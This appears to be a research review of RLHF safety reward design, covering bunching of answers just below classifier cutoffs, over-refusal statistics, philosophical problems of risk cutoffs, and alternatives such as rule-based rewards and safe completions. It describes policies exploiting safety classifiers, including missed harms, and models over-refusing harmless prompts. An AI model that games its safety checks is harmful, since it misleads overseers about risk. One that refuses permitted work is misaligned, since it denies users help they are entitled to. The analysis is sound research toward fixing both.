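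The two policies should also be equally safe. If the gated policy refused more harmless prompts but also gave far fewer harmful answers, the extra refusals might come from a stricter reward rather than from the gate. The developer could adjust the weight on safety in the smooth reward until both policies gave harmful answers equally often, as measured by a classifier that neither was trained against. Testing both policies without a service filter would keep blocked requests from being counted as refusals by the model. The count should include partial refusals and vague answers.

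Repeated training would take the most compute. In the Jev experiment, the two Llama runs with the cut reward ended 15 points apart on OR-Bench-Hard. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power takes about 16 runs of each kind. More test prompts wouldn't reduce this number much, because the sampling error on 1,319 prompts is only about one point.

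Suppose the starting model refuses 10% of harmless prompts, policies trained on the smooth reward refuse 25% on average, and equally safe policies trained on the gated reward refuse 40%. The gate would then account for 15 points of the 30-point increase. The other 15 points would also occur with the smooth reward, because of the data, the classifier's errors, or refusals spreading from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

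## Can a cutoff for each answer put safety first when harm is uncertain?

A cutoff can limit the chance of harm from each answer, but it can't put safety first across many answers, because the risks it permits add up. A hundred independent answers that each have a 4% chance of causing harm would all pass a 5% cutoff, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 98%. Moral philosophers have studied the same problem in theories that forbid some acts regardless of the benefits. Their solutions either let enough benefit outweigh harm or treat very similar cases differently.

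### Lexical priority under risk

One value has lexical priority over another if no gain in the second, however large, can outweigh any loss in the first. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives the example of Kant's view that one must keep a promise however much good breaking it would do. A reward gate gives this priority to passing the cutoff but not to safety itself, because it ranks the answers that pass by helpfulness alone.

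Lexical priority gives a clear verdict when an act is certain to cause harm. Huemer's argument concerns acts that have only some probability p of causing it:

1. A rule that gives harm lexical priority must forbid such acts whenever p is above zero, only when p is 1, or only when p is above some cutoff in between.
2. Almost every act has some chance of causing almost any kind of harm, so a rule that forbids every chance of harm forbids almost everything.
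3. Almost nothing is certain, so a rule that forbids only certain harm forbids almost nothing.
4. A rule with a cutoff in between permits some acts individually but forbids them in combination, even when neither act affects the other.

Huemer concludes that we should reject lexical priority.

A language model that followed the strictest rule, never to risk harm, could hardly answer anything. Even a cake recipe might cause an allergic reaction, and refusing a question about chest pain might delay treatment. A softer rule would choose the answer with the lowest chance of harm and use helpfulness only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach implausibly fanatical, because it minimises the chance of wrongdoing no matter what else is lost. The rule would choose a useless answer with a 0.0010% chance of harm over an excellent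 one with a 0.0011% chance. It would also favour refusing a harmless request whenever a refusal seemed even slightly safer, as Llama 2's reward did on tagged prompts.

### Two skiers and the criminal courts

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) illustrates the trouble with a cutoff. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. His moral theory permits killing someone who is deliberately attacking others, but never someone who endangers them by accident. Each skier is innocent with probability p, independently of the other.

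Suppose the marksman may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and p is 4%. The rule permits each shot on its own but forbids shooting both skiers, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², or 7.84%.

The marksman could avoid the contradiction by judging each shot separately. But Jackson and Smith also imagine a single bullet that could kill both skiers. Firing it would be one act with a 7.84% risk, so the rule would forbid it while still permitting the same two deaths with two bullets, even though the number of bullets shouldn't matter.

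Huemer's principle, which a cutoff violates, is that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where the acts interact. For example, cutting either of two wires alone might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. Two answers could interact in this way if each contained half of a dangerous procedure. The risks from the skiers don't interact, but the cutoff still gives conflicting verdicts.

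His main example is the criminal courts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But a court system that accepts any standard of proof short of certainty will almost certainly punish some innocent people if it tries enough cases. A strict ban on punishing the innocent therefore threatens to rule out criminal justice. A developer who trains a model with a safety cutoff is in a similar position, because one standard applies to a huge number of cases.

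### How the risk of many answers adds up

If n independent answers each have a chance p of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 100 answers that all pass a 5% cutoff. The calculation assumes that the risk scores are accurate probabilities, but many real classifiers produce scores that are not.

| Chance of harm per answer | Average number of harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
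|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2% | 2 | 87% |
| 4% | 4 | 98% |
| 4.9% | 4.9 | 99% |

Answers are predicted to bunch just on the passing side of a cutoff, and this bunching would increase the total harm. Suppose the cutoff is a 5% chance of harm. Passing answers have a 0.5% chance before training, and training moves them to 4.9% because riskier answers are more helpful. Every answer still passes, but the average number of harmful answers rises almost tenfold. The developer may have meant 5% as a limit that few answers would approach, but after training it would be close to the typical risk.

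The 98% figure also assumes that the answers' risks are independent. Suppose all 100 answers recommend the same drug dose, which has a 4% chance of being dangerous. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then only 4%, but if the dose is dangerous, all 100 answers are harmful. The risks could instead be linked so that exactly four of the 100 answers are always harmful, and then at least one harmful answer is certain.

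The average number of harmful answers is four in all these cases, because averages add up whether or not the risks are independent. Limiting the chance of at least one harmful answer therefore favours answers that fail together, even though a hundred simultaneous failures may be worse than a few scattered ones.

### A cutoff for each person, or for the whole sequence

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their proposal as applying the cutoff to the risk that each possible victim faces, rather than to the total chance of wronging someone. Each skier has only a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Likewise, a model could give 100 people one answer each at a 4% risk to that person, but it couldn't give one patient 100 answers about drug doses at a 4%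 risk each, because the risks to that patient would add up.

The patient's case shows that the original problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. Huemer raises this objection, as do Jackson and Smith (2016) in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*. Huemer also describes a soldier who can end a war in two ways, under a rule that no innocent person may face more than a 10% risk. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shot but permits the bombing, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying. Similarly, a chatbot with millions of users could satisfy the rule even if it were certain to harm some of them, as long as nobody could tell in advance which ones.

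In Huemer's version of Patrick Hawley's reply, *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), the cutoff instead limits the risk of a whole sequence of acts. Huemer calls this version an approximation. On this view, the acts are not morally independent. The marksman may shoot either skier, but after shooting one may not shoot the other.

Huemer objects that a limit on sequences becomes absurdly strict when there are many cases. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the cutoff, millions of trials would almost certainly take the total risk far above the cutoff. If every jury's convictions count towards one total, the standard of proof has to rise with each trial. If each jury counts only its own convictions, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence needs stronger evidence than a new jury does. Similarly, a language model under a 5%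 limit would refuse the second person to ask a question with a 4% risk because it had already answered the first.

### Judging each choice separately

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, instead applies the cutoff to each choice and denies that a combination of choices has its own risk limit. The marksman makes a separate choice about each skier, so shooting both is permitted, whether with one bullet or two. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, and the cutoff forbids shooting because the risk is 7.84%. Tarsney accepts this odd result as a drawback of the view.

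The problem is larger for a developer. Each answer may count as a separate choice, but releasing a model is one choice that covers all its answers. On Tarsney's view, releasing a model could therefore be wrong even if every answer it gives is acceptable.

Tarsney also argues that anyone who forbids certain harm absolutely but permits some risk of it has to accept a result like this. Suppose someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then it seems she may do this 1,000 times with different people, although the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996%. It shouldn't matter if she takes all the risks at once, presses one button instead of 1,000, or makes a single choice to press it. It also shouldn't matter if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people die. But then she may kill ten people for certain to save 10,000,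 which the absolute ban forbids. Anyone who keeps the ban has to explain which of these changes makes the act wrong.

Another way to defend lexical priority is to ignore very small risks. According to the Stanford entry, *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2020) combines such a rule with a strict ordering of values. One objection in the entry is that small risks add up over time. Another is that the result depends on how one divides the possible outcomes. For example, a safety system that ignored any risk below 1% could pass an answer with an 8% chance of harm if it divided that chance equally among ten separate categories.

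### Why 5% and not 4%?

Any cutoff also needs a reason for its exact value. Tarsney derives one from the case of a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise is better than any enjoyment and that breaking one is worse than any boredom.

If the promise is at least 50% likely, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Painting is then the only reasonable choice, whatever the man's attitude to risk. Below 50%, the game has a better chance of giving him at least an enjoyable afternoon, so this argument no longer shows that he should paint.

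The derivation sets the minimum caution that everyone should show, and Tarsney leaves room for stricter rules. That minimum would rule out an answer that was more likely than not to cause harm, but it gives a developer no reason to prefer a 5% cutoff to a 4% one.

### Cutoffs that depend on severity

A single cutoff treats a 4% chance of an insulting answer the same as a 4% chance of help with a mass-casualty weapon. A developer could instead set the limit at 5% for insults and 0.01% for weapons. This puts more weight on grave harm, but the risks within each category still add up across answers. If a million answers each had a 0.008% chance of helping someone build a weapon, all of them would pass the cutoff, and on average 80 would help someone build one.

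Tarsney warns that a rule based on both the chance and the seriousness of harm is hard to keep distinct from one that multiplies them and weighs the result against the benefits. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, combines the two approaches. His "Filtered Maximization" assigns each outcome a "duty value", removes acts whose expected duty value is too low, and picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. This closely resembles a reward gate, with a filter that can take severity into account. The accumulation problem remains if the filter is applied to each answer separately, so a developer still has to decide whether the act being judged is one answer or the release of the whole model.

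### A budget for total risk

A budget that limits the total risk across all answers accounts for how small risks add up. If the developer allows a 5% chance of at least one harm across a million independent answers, each answer can have a risk of only about 1 in 20 million, which is close to forbidding all risk.

A budget for the average number of harmful answers is easier to apply, because it doesn't require harms from different answers to be independent. For example, a limit of one harmful answer per thousand caps the average risk at 0.1% per answer. But like any limit on an average, it would permit one answer certain to cause harm if the other 999 carried no risk.

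Either kind of budget also makes whether an answer is allowed depend on earlier answers. Tarsney finds it implausible that a risk could be permissible for one person but not for another just because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". A developer would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to count risk per user, per day or over a model's lifetime.

### A high but finite weight on harm

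Huemer's own solution is to give harm a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of harm counts as p × W. A hundred answers that each have a 4% chance of harm together count as 4W. If the benefit of each answer exceeds 0.04W, the benefit of all 100 exceeds 4W, so answers that are worthwhile separately are also worthwhile together. This holds whether or not the risks are independent. But harm no longer has lexical priority, because a large enough benefit can outweigh even certain harm.

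Lexical priority can still hold under uncertainty if the benefits have an upper limit. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) uses standard expected utility theory to defend absolute moral rules. In an example from the Stanford entry, saving any number of lives has a value of at most 100, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify one with up to a 10% risk of doing so.

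The same arithmetic works for a reward. If helpfulness is at most 1 and W is 20, an answer with more than a 5% chance of harm always scores lower than a useless but harmless one. Risk below 5% still lowers the score, so an answer with a 4% risk needs a helpfulness above 0.8 to score higher than the useless one.

However, a limit on the benefit of each answer doesn't limit the total benefit. A hundred answers with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a 4% risk have a total benefit of 90 and a total expected harm of 80, so the rule favours giving them all, even though four would be harmful on average. A low enough cap on the total benefit would prevent this, but each further answer would then count for less because of the good the model had already done. The Stanford entry raises the same objection about saving lives, since saving a third person doesn't seem to matter less when two others are already safe.

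## Which reward designs reduce both exploitation and over-refusal?

No experiment has yet shown a reward design that reduces bunching, over-refusal and missed harm together. The best evidence is for rewarding helpful answers to harmless prompts, which cut over-refusal by more than half in two studies but let slightly more harm through. Smoothing the cutoff changes where answers bunch but doesn't remove the incentive that causes the bunching. Limiting how strongly selection favours high-scoring answers caps how much selection can amplify the harm that the classifier misses, but doesn't eliminate that harm.

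### Smoothing the cutoff

One way to remove a jump is to replace it with a slope. In the earlier worked example, helpfulness equals the risk score k and the cutoff is 0.5. A smoothed gate multiplies helpfulness by a factor that falls gradually from 1 to 0 around the cutoff:

reward = k × σ((0.5 − k)/w)

Here σ is the sigmoid and w is the width of the fall. When w is very small, this is almost a hard gate that gives failing answers no reward.

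Reward is highest at the risk level where slightly more risk would add as much reward through helpfulness as it would lose to the gate. This level is u gate widths below the cutoff, where u solves 1 + u + eᵘ = 0.5/w and w is the gate width.

| Width w | Best risk level | Share of helpfulness that the gate pays there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 88% |
| 0.085 | 0.39 | 78% |
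| 0.20 | 0.45 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

Smoothing therefore leaves a limited margin below the cutoff. The best risk level never falls below 0.39, whatever the smoothing width. Beyond a width of about 0.085, it rises again because such a gentle slope does little to discourage riskier answers.

Smoothing the gate also leaves most answers clustered just below the cutoff. With the hard gate and β = 0.05, 86% of passing answers had a risk between 0.4 and 0.5. With a smoothed gate of width 0.05, the same formula puts 86% of all answers between 0.3 and 0.5, so the cluster is about as large but covers twice the range. About 2.4% of answers now have a risk above 0.5, compared with 0.05% under a hard gate that gives failing answers zero reward.

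Smoothing reduces the penalty for some false alarms. At a width of 0.05, a harmless answer with a risk score of 0.52 keeps 40% of its reward instead of losing it all, which weakens the incentive to refuse. A harmless answer with a score of 0.9 still loses nearly everything. Since many safety classifiers give few intermediate scores, smoothing may change little for most false alarms. It also leaves the full helpfulness reward in place for harmful answers that the classifier scores near zero.

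Experiments give mixed support for graded rewards. Replacing the Jev judge's cutoff with its probability reduced the harmful responses that the judge confidently passed, but in mathematics, a soft gate did slightly worse than a hard one. Neither experiment compared smoothed and hard safety gates with the helpfulness branch held constant.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

A reward can also increase a lot when a bad score improves and only a little when a good score does. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives such a reward by defining a good answer as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference answer. Under the loss used to train most reward models, the probability of that preference is σ(r − r₀), where r and r₀ are the scores of the answer and the reference answer.

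Suppose the trained policy should favour answers in proportion to the probability that they are good, raised to the power 1/β. By the formula for the optimal policy, the right reward is then the logarithm of that probability. An answer that has to be both helpful and harmless must succeed twice. If the two judgements are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

reward = ln σ(helpfulness − its reference) + ln σ(harmlessness − its reference)

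Wang and colleagues give two examples of the effect, with β = 1. In the first, raising the probability that an answer beats the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the answer ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. The second compares an answer that has a 90% chance of success on each of two goals with one that has a 45% chance on one goal and 99% on the other. The two answers' raw scores have the same sum, but summing the transformed scores makes the balanced answer about 1.8 times as likely as the other.

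They tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty. They then used a larger reward model, not used in training, to measure how often answers beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed reward produced better results at every distance from the original model, and the improvement was largest where the policy had drifted furthest. It also reduced two shortcuts, needless lists and advice to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Such advice resembles over-caution, but the experiment didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

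In a test on helpfulness alone, neither subtracting the reference nor taking the logarithm helped by itself. The choice of reference matters a great deal, because one that is too easy to beat makes the reward level off early, while one that is too hard to beat leaves the raw score almost unchanged.

This reward can also encourage refusal, because the logarithm has no lower limit and a probability near zero brings a very large penalty. Suppose a helpful answer has success probabilities of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness, a false alarm lowers the second probability to 0.001, and a refusal has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.99. By the refusal rule, refusing has the higher expected reward once the chance of a false alarm exceeds 20%. If the reward were the product of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm, that threshold would be 74%. Both rewards rank any two answers with known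 probabilities the same way, but the logarithmic reward penalizes the risk of a false alarm much more.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a similar shape from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth less to someone who already has plenty. They transform the harmlessness score r and add the raw helpfulness score:

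```
f(r) = ln(r − τ + 1)   if r is above the threshold τ
f(r) = b(r − τ)        otherwise
```

With the paper's best settings, τ = 0 and b = 2, raising the score from −2 to −1 adds 2 to the reward, from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, and from 4 to 5 adds 0.18. The reward doesn't jump at the threshold τ, because both formulas give zero there and only the slope changes.

A judge model compared two versions of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, one trained on the transformed reward and the other on an untransformed sum of rewards. On harmlessness, it rated 55% of the comparisons as ties, and the transformed version won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, the transformed version won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the untransformed version was a weak opponent. For example, it replied that it didn't understand when asked for beginner tips on relaxation.

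Other settings gave erratic results. With b = 1, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model dodged requests. Under the refusal rule, it should have dodged less, since the penalty was smaller. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the helpfulness score instead, the helpfulness win rate was 49% with a threshold of −5, 15% with −3 and 59% with 0. These swings suggest that unstable training explains part of the results, so the experiment is weak evidence that the shape itself prevents over-refusal.

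### Rewarding help on harmless prompts

Developers can address over-refusal more directly by adding harmless prompts to the training data and giving refusals a low reward on those prompts. This lowers r₀ in the refusal rule. The Jev and Qwen experiments both included a penalty for refusing.

OpenAI published an early version. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break the desired behaviour into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the reward is

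helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The type of prompt determines which statements count toward the reward. Mu and colleagues choose the weights so that ideal answers outrank flawed ones, and flawed answers outrank unacceptable ones. Failing to comply with a prompt that the model should answer counts as unacceptable. The scoring therefore depends on the type of prompt, but the design sets no cutoff on an answer's score.

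They compared it with training on helpfulness data alone and with training that also used safety comparisons from human annotators. Human reviewers judged the answers, and the table gives the results as percentages.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| with human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| with rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

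Compared with the human data, the rules cut the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 15.3% to 3.0% but raised unsafe content from 0% to 2.7%. A test on real conversations showed the same tradeoff, with safe answers falling from 99.8% to 96.0%. The rules therefore changed the balance between over-refusal and safety without improving both.

In the first run with human data, the model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for harmless prompts, which included too few poorly rated refusals to teach the reward model that refusing them was bad. They then repeated the rule-based training with graders of different sizes, whose mean accuracy on hand-labelled answers ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. With larger graders, over-refusal fell while safety stayed about the same. This supports the prediction that a less reliable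 grader leads to more refusals, although the graders differed in more than their error rates.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, apply the idea to models that reason before answering. On harmless prompts that look harmful, the reward is

safety reasoning + γ₁ × consistency + γ₂ × usefulness

where both weights are 1 by default. A GPT-4o grader checks whether the reasoning recognises the prompt as harmless, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the answer is correct and helpful. Harmful prompts have a matching set of rewards, with an extra one for keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content.

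The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns give the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and the last gives an average safety score on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 3 | 3 | 8 | 51.7 |
| safety training without harmless prompts | 42 | 36 | 65 | 99.0 |
| safety training with harmless prompts | 10 | 18 | 39 | 96.1 |

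The average refusal rate fell from 47.7% to 22.3%, which undid about 59% of the increase caused by safety training. The safety score fell by 2.9 points, so the share of failures on harmful prompts rose from about 1% to 4%. The harmless training prompts came from FalseReject, so the improvement on that benchmark is less surprising, but refusals also fell on the other two benchmarks.

Sun and colleagues changed the data and the reward together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed. In their earlier experiment, Xue and colleagues found that better-matched harmless examples can produce a large drop without any change to the reward rule.

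*SAVeR2* also protects mathematics and coding by removing the part of each safety update that conflicts with updates from those tasks. If g_s is the safety update's gradient and g_r the reasoning tasks' gradient, and their inner product is negative, the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

The corrected update is at right angles to g_r, so to first order it no longer harms reasoning. Even with this correction, the model trained without harmless prompts refused almost half of the test prompts. Preserving mathematical ability evidently doesn't stop refusals from spreading to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

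### Partial help instead of refusal

Rewarding help on harmless prompts requires sorting the prompts first, which is hard when a hobbyist or an attacker could ask the same question. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. OpenAI's safe-completion method scores what the answer reveals instead of sorting the prompts.

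The method first fine-tunes the model on examples of three kinds of response: direct answers, general guidance without operational detail, and refusals that suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the product of helpfulness and safety described near the start as the reward. The helpfulness score counts both doing what the user asked and helping indirectly, such as by offering useful alternatives or clearly explaining a refusal. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking instructions to whether the answer would make harm materially easier.

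Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but a 30% chance of a zero safety score, which would reduce its reward to zero. A partial answer has a helpfulness of 0.7 and only a 5% chance of a zero safety score. The partial answer then has the higher expected reward, 0.665 compared with 0.63. A curt refusal worth 0.1 or a constructive refusal worth 0.5 would earn less than either answer.

Because a severe violation earns zero rather than a negative reward, risking one can still maximize the model's expected reward. If the partial answer weren't an option, a curt refusal would earn more on average than a full answer only if the full answer had more than an 89% chance of scoring zero. For a constructive refusal, that threshold would be 44%. Crediting constructive refusals makes unavoidable refusals more useful, but it also raises the reward for refusing a harmless question that the safety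 grader often misjudges.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and sampled four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and its failures were less severe. GPT-5 showed similar advantages over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

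The helpfulness comparison counts only answers that the grader labelled safe. If the refusal-trained version's most detailed answers were often unsafe, the comparison excluded them but kept the refusals, which would lower that version's average. Part of the helpfulness gain may come from this selection. The controlled comparison also replaced the whole safety-training procedure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. The paper dates from August 2025, so it can't show whether OpenAI still uses the method.

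Multiplication doesn't rule out bunching either. If safety falls steadily as detail increases, the reward peaks at some intermediate level of detail. But if the grader gives full marks up to a policy line and much lower marks beyond it, the product behaves like a cutoff smoothed over a narrow range. The answer with the highest reward is then close to the most detailed one that still gets full marks for safety. OpenAI's experiments measured safety, severity and helpfulness, but this prediction remains untested.

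### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trace over-refusal to reasoning that only confirms a decision the model would have made anyway. They try to make the reasoning explore how a request might be harmful, so that the model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. On harmful prompts, they pay the two parts of a response for opposite things:

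```
reasoning reward = min(harmfulness of the reasoning, 0.3)
answer reward    = 1 − harmfulness of the answer
```

OpenAI's moderation service supplies both harmfulness scores. On harmless prompts, the reward is a helpfulness score for the answer. More extreme reasoning doesn't increase the reward beyond the cap of 0.3, where the reward levels off instead of dropping, so the cap creates no jump.

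The first attempt added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. Answers to harmful prompts soon became safe, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where helpfulness also fell. The second attempt left out responses whose answers were already fully safe. This made the reasoning safer instead, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together in the starting model.

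The version that worked computes separate GRPO advantages for the reasoning and the answer. Training then makes the words in each part more or less likely based only on that part's reward.

The final model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. Training on answer safety alone gave 0.892, and the summed reward gave 0.910. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs for each method because results varied between runs. Averaging makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves only one final model per method, so the scores don't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

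The combined score is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares). It slightly favors unequal rates, since 100% and 85% give the same 0.93 as two rates of 93%. The score alone therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals.

In another test, an attacker started the model's reasoning with a few harmful sentences. SEAR's answers then averaged a safety score of 0.901 on one set of prompts, compared with 0.869 for training on answer safety alone. However, the same moderation service provided both the training reward and these scores, so the test can't detect harm that the service misses.

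The method produces harmful text in the reasoning by design, a drawback that the combined score doesn't measure. It therefore suits only services that hide the reasoning from users. It also conflicts with *SAVeR2* and the Qwen team's reward, which both penalise harmful reasoning.

### Limits on average risk

Safe RLHF (2023) limits the model's average harm score by adjusting the weight λ described earlier. The reward has no jump, so training doesn't push answers to cluster just below a particular score.

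But a single λ penalizes risk at the same rate on every prompt. Suppose a harmless answer gets 0.6 more reward than a refusal and has a risk score of 0.1, most of it a false alarm. If dangerous prompts elsewhere in the training data push λ up to 8, the answer's risk penalty is 0.8, so refusing scores higher. A limit on average risk also permits harm and over-refusal together. For example, a policy that refuses half of all prompts at no risk and answers the other half at 10% risk satisfies a 5% limit.

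Limiting the average risk for each prompt would stop the policy from trading risk between prompts. With a limit of 0.2 per prompt, the harmless answer above is allowed, so λ for that prompt is zero and the model should answer. The policy could still trade risk between answers to the same prompt, by refusing half the time and taking twice the permitted risk the other half. Preventing this would require a limit on every answer, which is a gate again and would pull answers towards the cutoff.

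Limits for each prompt are also hard to enforce with the few answers that GRPO samples. If 5% of answers are harmful and the classifier labels each answer as harmful or not, an average over eight answers has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, which is larger than the rate it estimates. Wachi and colleagues describe a successor, a 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, that applies the multiplier to best-of-N selection and still limits expected cost instead of setting a limit for each prompt.

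### Limits on concentration

All of these designs change what an answer earns. Wachi and colleagues instead limit how strongly selection can act on the rewards. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, first removes the answers that fail the safety filter and clips the remaining rewards to a fixed range. It then picks a passing answer at random, and multiplies the chance of picking an answer with clipped reward r by

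max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where λ makes the average multiplier 1 and a larger β makes the choice more even. A high reward helps an answer, but in proportion, whereas plain best-of-N selection always takes the highest.

Let κ be the share of passing answers that are missed harms. If the clipped rewards span a range D, the chance of picking a missed harm is at most

κ + √((D/β) · κ(1 − κ))

however many answers the model generates. (This is for exact averages. With a finite sample, the published guarantee depends on the classifier's average error.) In the earlier simulation, κ was 2.5% and the rewards spanned 4 after clipping. With β = 1, the ceiling is 34%, while plain selection with the most samples picked a missed harm almost every time. Quadrupling β halves the second term, but κ always remains.

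The same penalty could in principle replace the KL penalty in training. Suppose 1% of passing answers are missed harms, and each gets 0.5 more reward than a safe answer. At β = 0.05, missed harms would become 99.6% of passing answers under the exponential formula for KL-penalised training, and 11% under the proportional rule. The two penalties measure distance differently, so equal values of β aren't strictly comparable. Wachi and colleagues tested the penalty only for selecting answers, not for training.

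In the language model experiment, the ceiling helped with the Beaver reward model but hurt with Skywork. With Beaver, pessimistic sampling kept the rate of unsafe choices closer to where it started than plain selection did. With Skywork, it made an unsafe choice 8.7% of the time at 256 samples, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Skywork tended to rank safe answers above harmful answers that the cutoff missed, and pessimistic sampling weakens every ranking, including good ones. A developer could check a reward model's ranking beforehand by labelling a sample of passing answers as safe or harmful and comparing the highest rewards in each group.

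### The designs compared

The designs act at different points, so a developer could combine several, for example by smoothing the gate, rewarding help on harmless prompts and limiting concentration. No study described here tested such a combination.

In the table, "predicted" marks effects that follow from a model of the incentive, and "untested" marks effects that none of these studies measured. Where a study reported a rate of harmful answers, the table lists it under "missed harm", but that rate also includes harm that the training classifier detected.

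| Design | Bunching | Over-refusal | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed gate | untested; predicted to move and widen the pile | untested; predicted to fall if false alarms score near the cutoff | untested; predicted not to stop confident misses |
| Log-sigmoid rewards | untested; no jump | untested; less stock advice to see a professional | untested |
| Utility-inspired rewards | untested; no jump | dodged requests under some settings | untested |
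| Rule-based rewards | untested; no cutoff on each answer | 15.3% → 3.0%, compared with human data | untested; unsafe answers 0% → 2.7% |
| *SAVeR2* with harmless prompts | untested | 47.7% → 22.3% | untested; failures on harmful prompts 1% → 4% |
| Safe completions | untested; predicted if the safety score drops steeply | safe answers more helpful | untested; remaining failures less severe |
| Competing rewards | untested | combined score with safety 0.892 → 0.930 | untested |
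| Limit on average risk | untested; no pile predicted | untested; predicted if λ is high | untested |
| Constrained pessimistic sampling | untested | untested | has a ceiling; better than plain selection with Beaver, worse with Skywork |
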